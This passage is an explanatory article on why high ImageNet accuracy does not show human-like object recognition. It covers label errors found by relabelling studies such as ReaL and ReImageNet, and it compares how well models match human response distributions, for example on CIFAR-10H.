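# Why high ImageNet accuracy does not show that a model recognises objects as people do

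## ImageNet accuracy and what it is taken to show

An image classifier is a computer program that names what a photograph shows, choosing from a fixed list of names. Since about 2012 most classifiers have been neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs. Training adjusts the network's numerical settings until its answers mostly match the labels. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare classifiers. A classifier's accuracy on ImageNet is the share of test photographs it names correctly, and this is the usual basis for the claim that computers now recognise objects as well as people do. Accuracy does not show whether classifiers recognise objects in the way people do, which would include having difficulty with the same photographs and making the same mistakes.

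### The test and how it is scored

The full ImageNet collection holds over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), ImageNet's makers gathered the labels from crowd workers and took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Researchers who report "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always mean accuracy on a smaller part, ImageNet-1k. Teams competed on this subset in the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010.

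ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes. It has about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the contest's final test, whose labels the organisers did not publish. Outside the contest, researchers score their models on the validation images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) note in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that this score is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition. Some classes are familiar things, such as a computer mouse, a pier or a restaurant. Others are specialised, including 120 kinds of dog and the coucal, a bird that most people could not name.

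Every image has one stored answer, its ground-truth label. For each image the classifier computes a score for all 1,000 classes, and the scores put the classes in order. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images on which the highest-scoring class equals the ground-truth label. Top-5 accuracy is the share on which the label appears anywhere among the five highest. Write $y_i$ for the label of image $x_i$, and $R_k(x_i)$ for the $k$ classes that the model scores highest on that image. Then, over $N$ images,

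$$\text{top-}k\ \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i \in R_k(x_i)\,\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the label is in the set and 0 if it is not. The error rate is whatever remains up to 100%. Four invented images are enough to show the difference:

| Ground-truth label | Model's five highest classes, in order | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| teapot | teapot, coffeepot, pitcher, cup, vase | right | right |
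| komondor (a corded sheepdog) | Old English sheepdog, komondor, mop, poodle, wig | wrong | right |
| pier | suspension bridge, breakwater, pier, lakeside, seashore | wrong | right |
| spotlight | stage, electric guitar, microphone, drum, banjo | wrong | wrong |

This model has a top-1 accuracy of 25% and a top-5 accuracy of 75%. Random guessing over 1,000 classes would give 0.1% and 0.5%. The contest ranked its entrants by top-5 error, a lenient measure that suits photographs with several objects in them. Neither measure takes into account which wrong answer the model gave, so calling the spotlight a stage counts the same as calling it a banjo, though the first mistake is easier to understand.

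### How "human-level" recognition came to be claimed

The top-5 error of the contest's winning entry fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a deep neural network called AlexNet won, and to 6.7% in 2014. In a review of the contest, first circulated in 2014 and published in 2015, the organisers estimated human top-5 error at 5.1%.

In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues published the first result below the human error estimate. Their paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, combined the outputs of six networks and reached 4.94% error on the contest's test set. In the same month, *Batch Normalization* (2015) reported 4.82%, also from six networks. ResNet won that year's contest with 3.57%, and the 2017 winner reached 2.25%, after which the organisers retired the classification task. *Introduction to Computer Vision* repeats the story but credits ResNet with being the first to beat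 the human estimate, and mentions that some people called the result "super-human".

The human error rate of 5.1% is a weak basis for comparing models with people. He and colleagues report that it came from one annotator, who had trained on the validation images to learn which classes existed and used an interface that showed 13 example photographs beside each class name. That person labelled 1,500 test images and got about 77 wrong. For a sample of that size, sampling error alone is roughly one percentage point either way. The February result of 4.94% is well within that margin, so it is better read as a tie with one well-prepared person. ResNet's 3.57% is outside the margin, but the comparison is still with a single annotator.

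He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at object recognition in general. They noted that, in everyday object categories, machines still failed on cases trivial for people. The human and machine error totals were nearly equal in 2015, but the mistakes already looked rather different. He and colleagues reported that the human errors came mostly from fine distinctions, such as one dog breed against another, and from not knowing that a class was on the list. Their model did well on fine distinctions and made no top-5 errors in 113 classes, yet it missed 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants. They attributed its failures to multiple objects, small objects and wide variation within a class, and noted that it had particular trouble with images that required an understanding of context.

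Readers of the scores have often been less cautious. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, written for the forecasting group AI Impacts, says that image classifiers went from beginner to superhuman level between 2012 and 2015. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) made a more demanding comparison and put the crossing later. In a year-long experiment, five trained human labellers first went through 40,000 images and recorded every acceptable class for each, so that neither people nor models would be marked wrong for a defensible answer. They then took the full 1,000-class test. Only the newest models of 2020 equalled the best of the five. On the 590 classes that are objects rather than living things, people were ahead of the best model by 4% on ImageNet and by 10% on ImageNetV2, a later test set collected by closely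 following the original procedure.

### Where accuracy stands now

The best top-1 accuracy has barely risen since 2022. *Model soups* (2022) lists a model called CoCa at 91.0%, and *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) improved on the previous best by 0.1 percentage points, to about 91.1%. Both results come from fine-tuning, in which researchers train a network on a much larger collection of data and then continue training it on ImageNet. Linear probing, a stricter procedure, leaves the pre-trained network unchanged and trains only one simple layer on top of it. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reported a record 89.3% with this procedure. The record model had a top-5 accuracy of 97.4%, while a rival with slightly lower top-1 accuracy reached 98.5% on top-5. Even with linear probing, these two models therefore have top-5 error rates of only 2.6% and 1.5%, far below the old human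 estimate.

In August 2026 Volkov and colleagues scored ten current models against the original labels, leaving out the 1,886 validation images in which they found no object from any of the 1,000 classes. EVA-02, a model fine-tuned on ImageNet, came first with 91.33%. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose chat model from OpenAI that accepts images, got 72.54%. That is lower than the 78.4% top-1 accuracy of the best single network that He and colleagues trained in 2015, on very nearly the same images, but it would be odd to conclude that GPT-5.4 is worse at recognising things. The testing partly explains its low score. Kisel (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, shows that scores for such models vary substantially with the protocol, such as whether the tester discards answers worded differently from the official class names, and that correcting the labels raises scores by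 up to 10.8%. A network trained on ImageNet's own labels has also had 1.2 million examples from which to learn how the dataset uses its class names, and this probably accounts for part of a high score.

### Human-level and human-like

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish human-level systems from human-like ones. A human-level system scores as high as people do on a task, while a human-like system resembles people in its pattern of right, wrong and uncertain answers, whatever its score. They add that a human-like system should also reproduce the spread of answers found across a population, since people often disagree.

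A system can have human-level accuracy without being human-like, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a group of people label 100 photographs, and the majority answer is correct on 90. The ten failures show dim or half-hidden objects. On another twenty, only a narrow majority is right, and many people give the same wrong answer, such as calling a husky a wolf. System A gets 95 right, including all ten of the dim or half-hidden objects. Its five errors are on sharp, well-lit pictures that no one in the group got wrong, such as a teapot on a lawn that it calls a golf ball. System B gets only 70 right. It gives the same wrong names as people on the ten photographs where the majority failed, and the popular wrong answer on the twenty that divided the group. System A is therefore human-level but not human-like, while System B is much more human-like than A but well below human-level accuracy.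 A reader who used accuracy to measure likeness to people would wrongly rank A above B.

Behavioural alignment is agreement between a model's responses and people's. In 2021 Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues used "aligned" in this sense in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, where they wrote of machines "aligned with the decision behaviour of humans". Some researchers use the term scientific alignment when the purpose is to test a model as an account of how human vision works. Both terms are distinct from alignment with human values, which concerns whether a system does what people want or ought to want. Behavioural alignment can conflict with alignment with human values. For example, a program that reads X-rays and misses exactly the tumours that doctors miss is behaviourally well aligned, but patients would be better served by a program that found those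 tumours.

### The argument from accuracy to likeness, and why it fails

The case against reading human-likeness off an ImageNet score has five premises.

1. Accuracy measures agreement with a stored label.
2. The label is not a record of what people answer when they see the image.
3. A given accuracy is compatible with many different patterns of error.
4. The measured error patterns of accurate models often differ from people's.
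5. Even identical answers can rest on different cues, a cue being any feature of the image that can support an answer, such as outline, texture or background.

Therefore accuracy alone does not establish human-like recognition.

Accuracy measures agreement with a label, and its formula includes no human responses. People helped make the labels, but a label may still differ from what people would say they see. Volkov and colleagues report that the search query used to retrieve a photograph typically determined its label, and they judge about 12% of the labels to be wrong. Even a correct label can differ from people's responses. Ying and colleagues give the example of The Dress, a photograph of a garment whose true colour anyone could check, though viewers disagreed about what colour they saw. A model that always named the true colour would have perfect accuracy on that image but would agree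 with only some of the viewers.

Two classifiers that each label 45,000 of the 50,000 validation images correctly have the same accuracy, but they may share all 5,000 of their errors or none of them. A human-like system and one quite unlike people can therefore get the same score, so a high score does not show that a model recognises objects as people do.

The counting argument shows that a model could be accurate without recognising objects as people do, but only experiments can show whether this happens in practice. People took the photographs and chose the categories, so a network trained to do well on them may also pick up human habits. If every accurate model made errors like people's, accuracy would be a usable proxy for human-like recognition. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 human observers and found that people and models tended to fail on different images.

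A model can give the same answers as a person while using different cues, and comparing their answers cannot reveal this. Models can exploit what Geirhos and colleagues call shortcuts, regularities that happen to hold in both the training and the test images. If nearly every photograph of a certain fish shows it in an angler's hands, a network that has learned to detect the hands will name the fish correctly, just as a person looking at the fish would. In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and both of these from its physical machinery. Ying and colleagues use this distinction to make the same point, that a system can give human-like answers without taking human-like steps.

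High accuracy is still some evidence that a model recognises objects as people do. People give the labelled answer, or something close to it, for most ordinary photographs, and a model that scores 91% must often give it too. The closer both get to 100%, the fewer images there can be that one gets right and the other gets wrong. But accuracy does not show how a model behaves on the images that it or people get wrong, or what it relies on to classify the rest.

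None of this proves that models are unlike people. A model with 90% accuracy may recognise objects just as people do, but the score would not show it. The experimental evidence is also mixed. Geirhos and colleagues, who found the mismatch between models' errors and people's, also found that it shrank on several of their sets of altered images in models trained on much larger datasets.

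## What counts as correct on ImageNet

Some of a classifier's errors on ImageNet are mistakes about the picture and others are due to faulty labels, but a top-1 score counts both the same way. The faulty labels come largely from how ImageNet's makers collected them. They asked people to confirm a name that a web search had already supplied, rather than asking what the photograph showed.

### How a photograph got its label

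*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's makers collected its photographs. They took a class from the WordNet hierarchy, such as the whippet, a breed of dog. They searched for its WordNet synonyms on several search engines, with and without the parent category added ("whippet dog"), and repeated the searches in other languages. Every photograph they retrieved already had a label, the class they had searched for.

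The makers then hired workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw the definition of one class, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate photographs, and selected every photograph that contained an object of that class. The makers told workers to ignore clutter. Several workers saw each grid, and a photograph entered the dataset if a large enough majority selected it. Workers could reject a photograph but could not suggest a better name, and they did not know what the other classes were.

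Each image has a single label because the people who built ImageNet started from a name and looked for pictures of it. Sometimes two searches found the same picture. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) report in *When does dough become a bagel?* that 797 validation images have pixel-for-pixel identical copies in the training set, each with a different label there. They could check the labels of 331 training copies against a fuller list of acceptable answers, and about two thirds of those labels were acceptable.

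Asking workers to confirm a name also encourages them to say yes. Tsipras and colleagues asked new workers the same question about 10,000 validation images, but tested other plausible classes as well as the stored label. For nearly 40% of the images, workers confirmed some other class at least as often as the stored label. Even when a picture showed a single object, they often accepted several names for it, sometimes as many as ten. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, for example, and someone shown a terrier and one breed name has little reason to reject it. Workers accepted far fewer names when they had to choose among the candidates side by side.

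An image's label does not always name the most prominent object. Shankar and colleagues show a photograph labelled "picket fence" in which the fence is behind a groom, a gown and a bow tie. Tsipras and colleagues asked workers to choose the main object in each of 10,000 images. Their choices matched the label only about 80% of the time, although the label was among the few options they saw. In 650 of the 2,156 images found to contain several objects, most workers chose a main object other than the labelled one.

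### Four faults in the labels

Some labels are wrong. One validation photograph is labelled "Saharan horned viper", but Volkov and colleagues concluded that the snake is a sidewinder, an American rattlesnake. The two species have evolved to look so similar that non-experts can barely tell them apart. A reverse image search settled the question by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Wrong labels are especially common in some classes. For *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), an expert checked four classes from the weasel family. The label was right for 68% of the images labelled "mink", 44% of those labelled "weasel" and 32% of those labelled "polecat". Of the 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret", only one showed that species, and 80% showed domestic ferrets.

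Some ImageNet images have a correct label, but several other labels would also be correct. Volkov and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled "computer mouse". It shows a mouse on a full desk, and they also found the desk itself, a computer keyboard, a space bar, a mobile phone, a window shade, a T-shirt and a hooded sweatshirt. All eight are ImageNet classes, but top-1 accuracy counts any answer other than "computer mouse" as an error.

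Some classes overlap so much that you can't tell from a picture which one is right. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" are separate classes, although people now use the words interchangeably. "Sunglasses" and "sunglass" are also separate. WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires with sunlight, but Kisel and colleagues found that the images in both classes show sunglasses. Tsipras and colleagues found several pairs of this kind that no model could tell apart much better than chance.

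Finally, some images show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Kisel and colleagues found voles in the weasel-family classes, and ImageNet has no class for voles, so every possible answer for those images is wrong. Whether an image counts as one of these can depend on how a relabeller treats class names. All 50 validation images labelled "canoe" show kayaks, and there is no kayak class, so all 50 labels are wrong unless the relabeller renames the class "kayak". Volkov and colleagues preferred to revise names to fit the images.

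Asking for the main object would not fully solve the problem of giving each image a single label, because, as Volkov and colleagues point out, people still have to judge which object is dominant. In one of their examples, a doormat fills most of the picture but isn't what a viewer notices first. In another, a small hockey puck draws attention immediately.

### The relabelling studies of 2020 and 2022

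Researchers have tried several times to replace the original labels with better ones. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) used models to suggest names and people to judge them. They started with 19 models and kept six whose suggestions covered nearly every name that experts had accepted on a sample of 256 images. When all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without asking anyone. Five raters judged each of the remaining 24,889 images, answering yes, no or maybe to up to eight names at a time. The researchers then estimated each rater's reliability and used the estimates to combine the answers. The resulting set, ReaL (short for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images received no label and do not count towards a model's score.

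Beyer and colleagues then scored the original labels against ReaL as if they were a model's answers. They got 90.02%, slightly less than the two best single models of the time, at 90.55% and 90.54%. One of those models had helped to suggest the candidate names, which may have favoured it a little. Among the weaker half of the models they tested, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on ReaL, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half.

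A model's accuracy on ImageNet probably depends partly on how it chooses among several correct names. Most photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking one of the correct names at random would match the stored label on about 30% of these images, but two of the stronger models matched it on 71%. The models had apparently learned which name ImageNet tends to use for such a scene. A person looking at the photograph for the first time would not have this knowledge of the dataset.

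Shankar and colleagues compared models with people using multi-label accuracy, which counts any accepted name as correct. To find the accepted names, three of the researchers judged 182,597 distinct predictions by 72 models. The typical model scored 8.9 points higher on multi-label accuracy than on top-1.

The five people who took the test were all authors of the paper. They had trained on other ImageNet images, and during the test they could consult a written guide and 100 example photographs of each class. On 1,000 validation images they scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best model scored 95.5%. The best person's lead over that model was statistically significant in the study's own analysis (p = 0.037), so calling people and models equal overstates the models' performance.

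Among the 2,000 images, 1,000 of which came from ImageNetV2, there were ten that all five people got wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. There were 27 that all 72 models got wrong, and 19 of those showed objects, including a cup and a nail. Only two images, both of dogs, were in both groups.

Vasudevan and colleagues examined a strong model's mistakes one by one. The model had 89.5% top-1 accuracy, and on about 20,000 validation images it made 676 apparent mistakes even under multi-label scoring. A panel of five decided that 298 of these (44%) should not count against it, because the answer was acceptable, the case was unclear or the label was wrong. For example, the model had answered "bagel" for a picture of an unbaked bagel labelled "dough". It had also called a yellow car a taxi. To check, the panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, then found pictures of that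 city's taxis with the same model of car and the same licence plate design.

Of the 378 mistakes that remained, the panel judged about 40% to be major, meaning that a person who understood the class definitions would find the answer obviously wrong. In one, the model called dough a jigsaw puzzle. Many real errors therefore remained even after better labels had removed many apparent ones. On the 1,000 images that people had also labelled, the best model now scored 98.6%, against 97.4% for the best person from the 2020 study. On objects alone, the person still scored slightly higher, with 99.0% against the model's 98.8%.

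The panel reviewed only images that the model had apparently got wrong, so it could not find cases where the model's prediction matched a wrong label. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and later work suggests that such cases are common.

### ReImageNet

In August 2026 Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet, a new annotation of all 50,000 validation images. The researchers trained seven annotators aged 16 to 50, none of them an expert in a field such as zoology. The annotators reversed the original procedure by looking at the images in a class first, then writing a definition that fitted them and renaming the class if necessary. Then, image by image, they drew a box around each object from any of the 1,000 classes and named it. They could ignore the suggested boxes and names generated by two models.

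At first the annotators tried to label every object they could find. They gave this up because some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and the labels depended on how hard each person looked. Instead, they labelled whatever stood out on first viewing. The results for the 50,000 images were as follows.

| What the annotators found | Original label right | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|
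| One ImageNet class | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several ImageNet classes | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| No ImageNet class | – | 1,886 |

The right-hand column adds up to 6,036 images, which are the 12% with wrong labels already mentioned and include the 3.8% with no valid class. Another 33.3% of images show several classes, usually including the original label. Only 57% of the images meet the assumption behind top-1 accuracy, that an image shows one class and has the right label for it.

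These percentages depend partly on the annotators' rules. Earlier relabelling studies found several valid labels on 11.0% to 21.6% of images, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their early attempt to label everything. They also list other limits: the annotators all had a European background, had to rely on online references for wildlife, and may have been influenced by the models' suggestions. A second round of checking was still under way at publication, but the researchers expected it to make only minor changes.

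The new labels helped some models much more than others. The table gives accuracy in per cent, excluding images with no valid class. The last two columns cover images that show a single class.

| Model | How it learned | Original labels | New labels | Single class, original label right | Single class, original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | supervised on ImageNet | 91.33 | 91.38 | 96.91 | 35.58 |
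| EfficientNetV2 | supervised on ImageNet | 87.07 | 88.23 | 93.79 | 36.74 |
| SigLIP2-g | images paired with text | 86.74 | 88.99 | 94.23 | 42.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal chat model | 72.54 | 77.64 | 80.92 | 46.11 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal chat model | 70.95 | 77.04 | 78.88 | 45.71 |

The supervised models, which learned from ImageNet's own training labels, gained at most 1.2 points when scored against the new labels, while the multimodal models gained between five and six. On single-class images whose original label was wrong, the order of the models is nearly reversed. GPT-5.4 names the object correctly on 46% of these images and EVA-02 on 36%, although EVA-02 is far ahead overall.

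EVA-02 gained almost nothing even though the new scoring accepts more answers. An earlier relabelling of 31,250 images by the same group helps explain why. Kisel reports that EVA-02's answers matched the original labels on 90.13% of those images and were correct under the new labels on 90.04%, but were correct under both on only 84.37%. On 5.76% of the images, or about 1,800, the model's answer matched the original label but was not accepted by the relabellers. The full set contained 2,972 images with a wrong original label and at least one valid class, so EVA-02 had repeated the wrong label on about 60% of them.

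The model had probably learned these wrong answers from the training images, whose labels came from the same procedure. Kisel and colleagues also found many wrong labels in the training images of the four weasel-family classes. A network trained on many domestic ferrets labelled "black-footed ferret" will learn to use that name for them. Its answer will then match the wrong label on a test image, while a person's correct answer, "domestic ferret", will not.

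### Images that every classifier misses

If a label is wrong, even very good classifiers may disagree with it. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined how this affects the images that researchers regard as hardest. Guo ran 66 supervised classifiers on the validation set and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. ReImageNet has a definite verdict for 1,833 of these, and 61% of those 1,833 have a wrong label. The figure for the whole validation set is 11.1%, slightly lower than the figure from Volkov and colleagues because Guo excluded images with an uncertain annotation.

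The relation behind this result is simple. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels among all images, $f$ the share of all images that every classifier misses, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that every classifier misses. The share of wrong labels among the missed images is then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

By Guo's counts, 11.1% of the images are wrongly labelled. All 66 classifiers missed the stored label on about 3.7% of images, and 61% of those images were wrongly labelled. This means that all 66 missed the stored label on about 21% of the wrongly labelled images but only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones, a roughly thirteenfold difference. On the other 79% or so of the wrongly labelled images, at least one classifier gave the stored label.

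Many of the other missed images are not clear failures of recognition either. A further 26% are correctly labelled but show several classes, so the models may have named something else in the picture. For 71% of the missed images, at least one of the 66 models named a class that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the image. Only 11%, or 204 images, show a single, correctly labelled class that no model identified, and these best fit the usual idea of a hard picture.

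Label errors matter when researchers build a test set from images that current models get wrong. Guo found that in ImageNet-Hard, one such test set, 32% of the pictures reused from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. The problem is avoidable. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear images of single objects from those the models had failed on. One annotator judged 10% of its labels wrong, which is no higher than in ImageNet itself.

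Guo's figures depend on which relabelling one trusts, but the main finding holds either way, since 69% of the images that all 66 classifiers miss have a wrong label under ReaL. ReImageNet and ReaL agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Because most labels are right, they would agree on about 77% even if each had marked the same number of labels wrong at random. At least one relabelling marks 9,858 labels as wrong, but both mark only 3,008 of these as wrong. Part of the disagreement arises because ReaL's raters could accept only names that models had suggested, whereas ReImageNet's annotators could name any object they noticed. ReaL's raters accepted none of the suggested names on 6% of images.

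### What a model's recorded errors contain

EVA-02's answer differs from the original label on about 4,170 of the images that contain a valid class. On about 1,400 of these, the original label is wrong and ReImageNet accepts the model's answer. At least a third of the model's recorded errors are therefore correct by the newer standard, even before counting images on which it named a different object from the labelled one.

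Totals and rankings are more reliable than this might suggest. Shankar and colleagues found that multi-label accuracy rose almost linearly with top-1 accuracy across their 72 models, so the original labels were still a fair guide to which model was better. Comparisons between the two types of model in ReImageNet's table are less reliable, because wrong labels lower the multimodal models' scores more.

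Label errors affect claims about which images a model gets wrong much more than claims about its overall accuracy. EVA-02's total barely changed in the partial relabelling, although about 1,800 of its correct answers became errors and a similar number of errors became correct. Some of those errors became correct because Kisel accepted any answer on images with no valid class. Someone who used the original labels to study EVA-02's mistakes would have included many answers that were correct under the new labels and missed many that were wrong.

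Wrong labels also distort comparisons between models and people. If a person and a model both call the snake in the Utah photograph a sidewinder, both are marked wrong against the original label, and their shared correct answer looks like a shared error. Such cases can also affect statistics that measure agreement in errors. If the model instead gives the original label, "Saharan horned viper", it scores a point and the person does not. A comparison of human and machine errors therefore needs checked labels, or images simple enough that the label is not in doubt.

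### Better labels are still not human answers

Relabelling brings the labels closer to what is in the picture, but not necessarily to what people would answer. Most people who saw the snake would probably say "snake", which is not one of the 1,000 classes, and many would guess wrong if they had to choose a species. The correction to "sidewinder" is based on where the photograph was taken. A model that gives this answer is right about the animal, but its answer is not evidence that it sees the picture as most people do.

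The people who relabelled the images were trying to find out what each photograph showed, and they used whatever helped. Shankar and colleagues consulted a dog-show judge, and the panel in the 2022 review searched the web for licence plates. Sometimes one panel member noticed evidence that the other four had missed, and the discussion changed the verdict. This method is sensible for that purpose, but it discards the other four members' first impressions. ReaL's raters also disagreed, and Beyer and colleagues combined their votes to decide whether to keep each name. A record of human responses would instead keep the share of people who gave each answer.

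Multi-label accuracy also fails to reflect how people answer because it treats every accepted label as equally good. A model that labels the image of the full desk "window shade" gets the same credit as one that labels it "computer mouse" or "desk", even if most people would name the desk and hardly any would name the window shade.

ReImageNet's annotators could mark an object as dominant if it caught their attention immediately, which gives some evidence of what people notice. So far only 668 of the 16,666 images with several classes have such a mark. The mark also reflects the judgement of trained annotators who had studied the class beforehand, and it does not show how many other people would have named the same object.

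## Human answers as the standard instead of the label

To find out whether a classifier answers as people do, researchers have to show people the same images and score the model against their answers rather than the ground-truth labels. People often disagree about an image, so the score depends on whom the researchers asked and how they combined the answers.

### Modal response and response distribution

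The simpler method uses the modal response, the answer most people give to an image. If $r_i$ is the model's answer to image $i$ and $h_i$ is the modal response, then over $n$ images

$$\text{modal agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,r_i = h_i\,\right].$$

The score is calculated like top-1 accuracy, but with people's most common answer in place of the label. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) applied it to 80 object silhouettes that ten observers had sorted into 16 categories, and reported accuracy against the true category separately.

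Modal agreement ignores everyone who gave a less common answer. The alternative is to compare the model with the response distribution, the shares of people who give each possible answer. A classifier's scores can be converted into probabilities that add up to 1, which makes the comparison possible. Write $p_i(c)$ for the share of people who answer $c$ to image $i$, and $q_i(c)$ for the model's probability for $c$. The cross-entropy for that image is

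$$H(p_i, q_i) = -\sum_{c} p_i(c)\,\ln q_i(c),$$

and researchers average it over all images. Lower is better. The logarithm heavily penalises a model that gives a tiny probability to an answer that many people chose.

Suppose a photograph has the label "wolf", and of ten people who see it, six say "dog" and four say "wolf". Three models respond as follows.

| Model | Probability of wolf | Probability of dog | Matches label | Matches modal response | Cross-entropy |
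|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 1% | yes | no | 2.77 |
| B | 1% | 99% | no | yes | 1.85 |
| C | 40% | 60% | no | yes | 0.67 |

For model A the sum is $-0.6\ln 0.01 - 0.4\ln 0.99 \approx 2.77$. Model A scores best against the label. B and C tie against the most common human answer, and C scores best against the full distribution of answers. B has a lower cross-entropy than A because it gives a high probability to the answer that six people gave, while A gives a high probability to the answer that four gave.

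Model C matches the ten people exactly, yet its cross-entropy is not zero. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, set out the reason:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The term $H(p)$ is the entropy of people's answers, which measures how divided they are. It is 0.67 here, and no model can reduce it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, depends on the model and is 2.09 for A, 1.18 for B and zero for C. A cross-entropy of 0.67 is therefore the best possible on this photograph but would be poor on one that everybody called a dog.

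If model C had to give a single answer, it would give "dog" every time, as B would. C resembles people only in its probabilities, so distribution scoring assumes that a 40% probability of "wolf" is comparable to 40% of people saying "wolf".

The choice between the two methods can also change which real model looks more human, though this example comes from a task very different from object recognition. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, had multimodal models answer five questions about 300 TikTok posts. They compared the models with the majority vote on the two questions where human annotators mostly agreed, and with the distribution of human responses on the other three. The largest Qwen model did best on the questions with good agreement. Annotators were divided on whether a post was intolerant, and on that question a model a tenth of its size came closer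 to their distribution.

### CIFAR-10H

The best-known collection of response distributions for photographs is CIFAR-10H. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built it from the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 colour images in ten familiar classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck. They chose this set partly because its images are only 32 pixels square. People make few errors on sharp photographs with clearly separate categories, so a modest number of responses to such photographs would have revealed little disagreement.

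The researchers recruited 2,571 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker classified 200 images by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the picture, with the positions shuffled and no time limit. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials to check attention, and they excluded the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these. That left 511,400 responses, about 51 per image.

On most images, people agreed with the label and with one another. Guo found that the most common vote differs from the label on only 0.8% of images, so replacing the labels with those votes could change a model's score by at most 0.8 percentage points. The full distributions of votes contain more information, mostly from a minority of images. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* reports that about 30% of images account for most of the human uncertainty.

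Peterson and colleagues compared eight networks with these distributions. They first trained each network on CIFAR-10's ordinary labels, then continued training it on either more labels or the human votes. They trained each network on 9,000 of the 10,000 images at a time and tested it on the other 1,000, so it could not have memorised the votes it was tested on. The table shows the cross-entropy for five of the eight networks.

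| Network | Against labels, before further training | Against human votes, before | Against human votes, after training on more labels | Against human votes, after training on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| ResNeXt | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| PyramidNet | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Shake-Shake | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| ResNet | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

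Shake-Shake was the state of the art among the eight networks and fit the labels best, but three others matched people's answers more closely before the further training. After training on people's votes, Shake-Shake matched them most closely. Peterson and colleagues found that using the votes did not reduce accuracy, so high accuracy was compatible with a closer match to people's answers, which ordinary training on labels had not produced.

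Part of the original gap came from overconfidence. A technique called mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with labels blended to match, makes networks less certain without using human votes. It reduced ResNet's cross-entropy to 0.36, almost as low as training on votes did, but it did not help Shake-Shake, which ended at 0.63. Another experiment gave every image in a class the same average distribution, so a network could learn that people confuse cats with dogs but not which cats look like dogs. This brought the eight networks to between 0.33 and 0.44, compared with 0.26 to 0.35 with each image's own votes. People's responses to an individual picture therefore provide information beyond lower confidence and knowledge of which classes are similar.

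Training on the votes from the start had other modest benefits. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set that included less typical members of the classes, such as a zebra for "horse". Further training on votes rather than labels also made networks somewhat more resistant to one kind of adversarial attack, a small change to the pixels designed to cause an error. Under a stronger attack, accuracy was 1% with votes and 0% with labels.

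Training on votes can help simply because the votes correct wrong labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated this effect from that of the vote distribution. They collected about six new judgements for each of a set of handwritten digits, then trained networks on the original labels, the new majority answers or the full distributions. For one network, on digits that divided the annotators, most of the gain in likeness to people came from the distributions. The KL divergence from people was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with majority answers and 0.67 with distributions. Accuracy was 73.9%, 73.7% and 76.6%, respectively.

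Pavlovic and colleagues warn against extending their results to natural images, but Singh and colleagues had made a similar comparison on photographs. They took 1,103 CIFAR-10H images covering all levels of disagreement, and trained classifiers on either people's votes or the majority answer from those votes. Both kinds of classifier were about 78% accurate, with no significant difference. The classifiers trained on votes were clearly closer to people, with a KL divergence of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for those trained on majority answers.

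### Labels that people do not share

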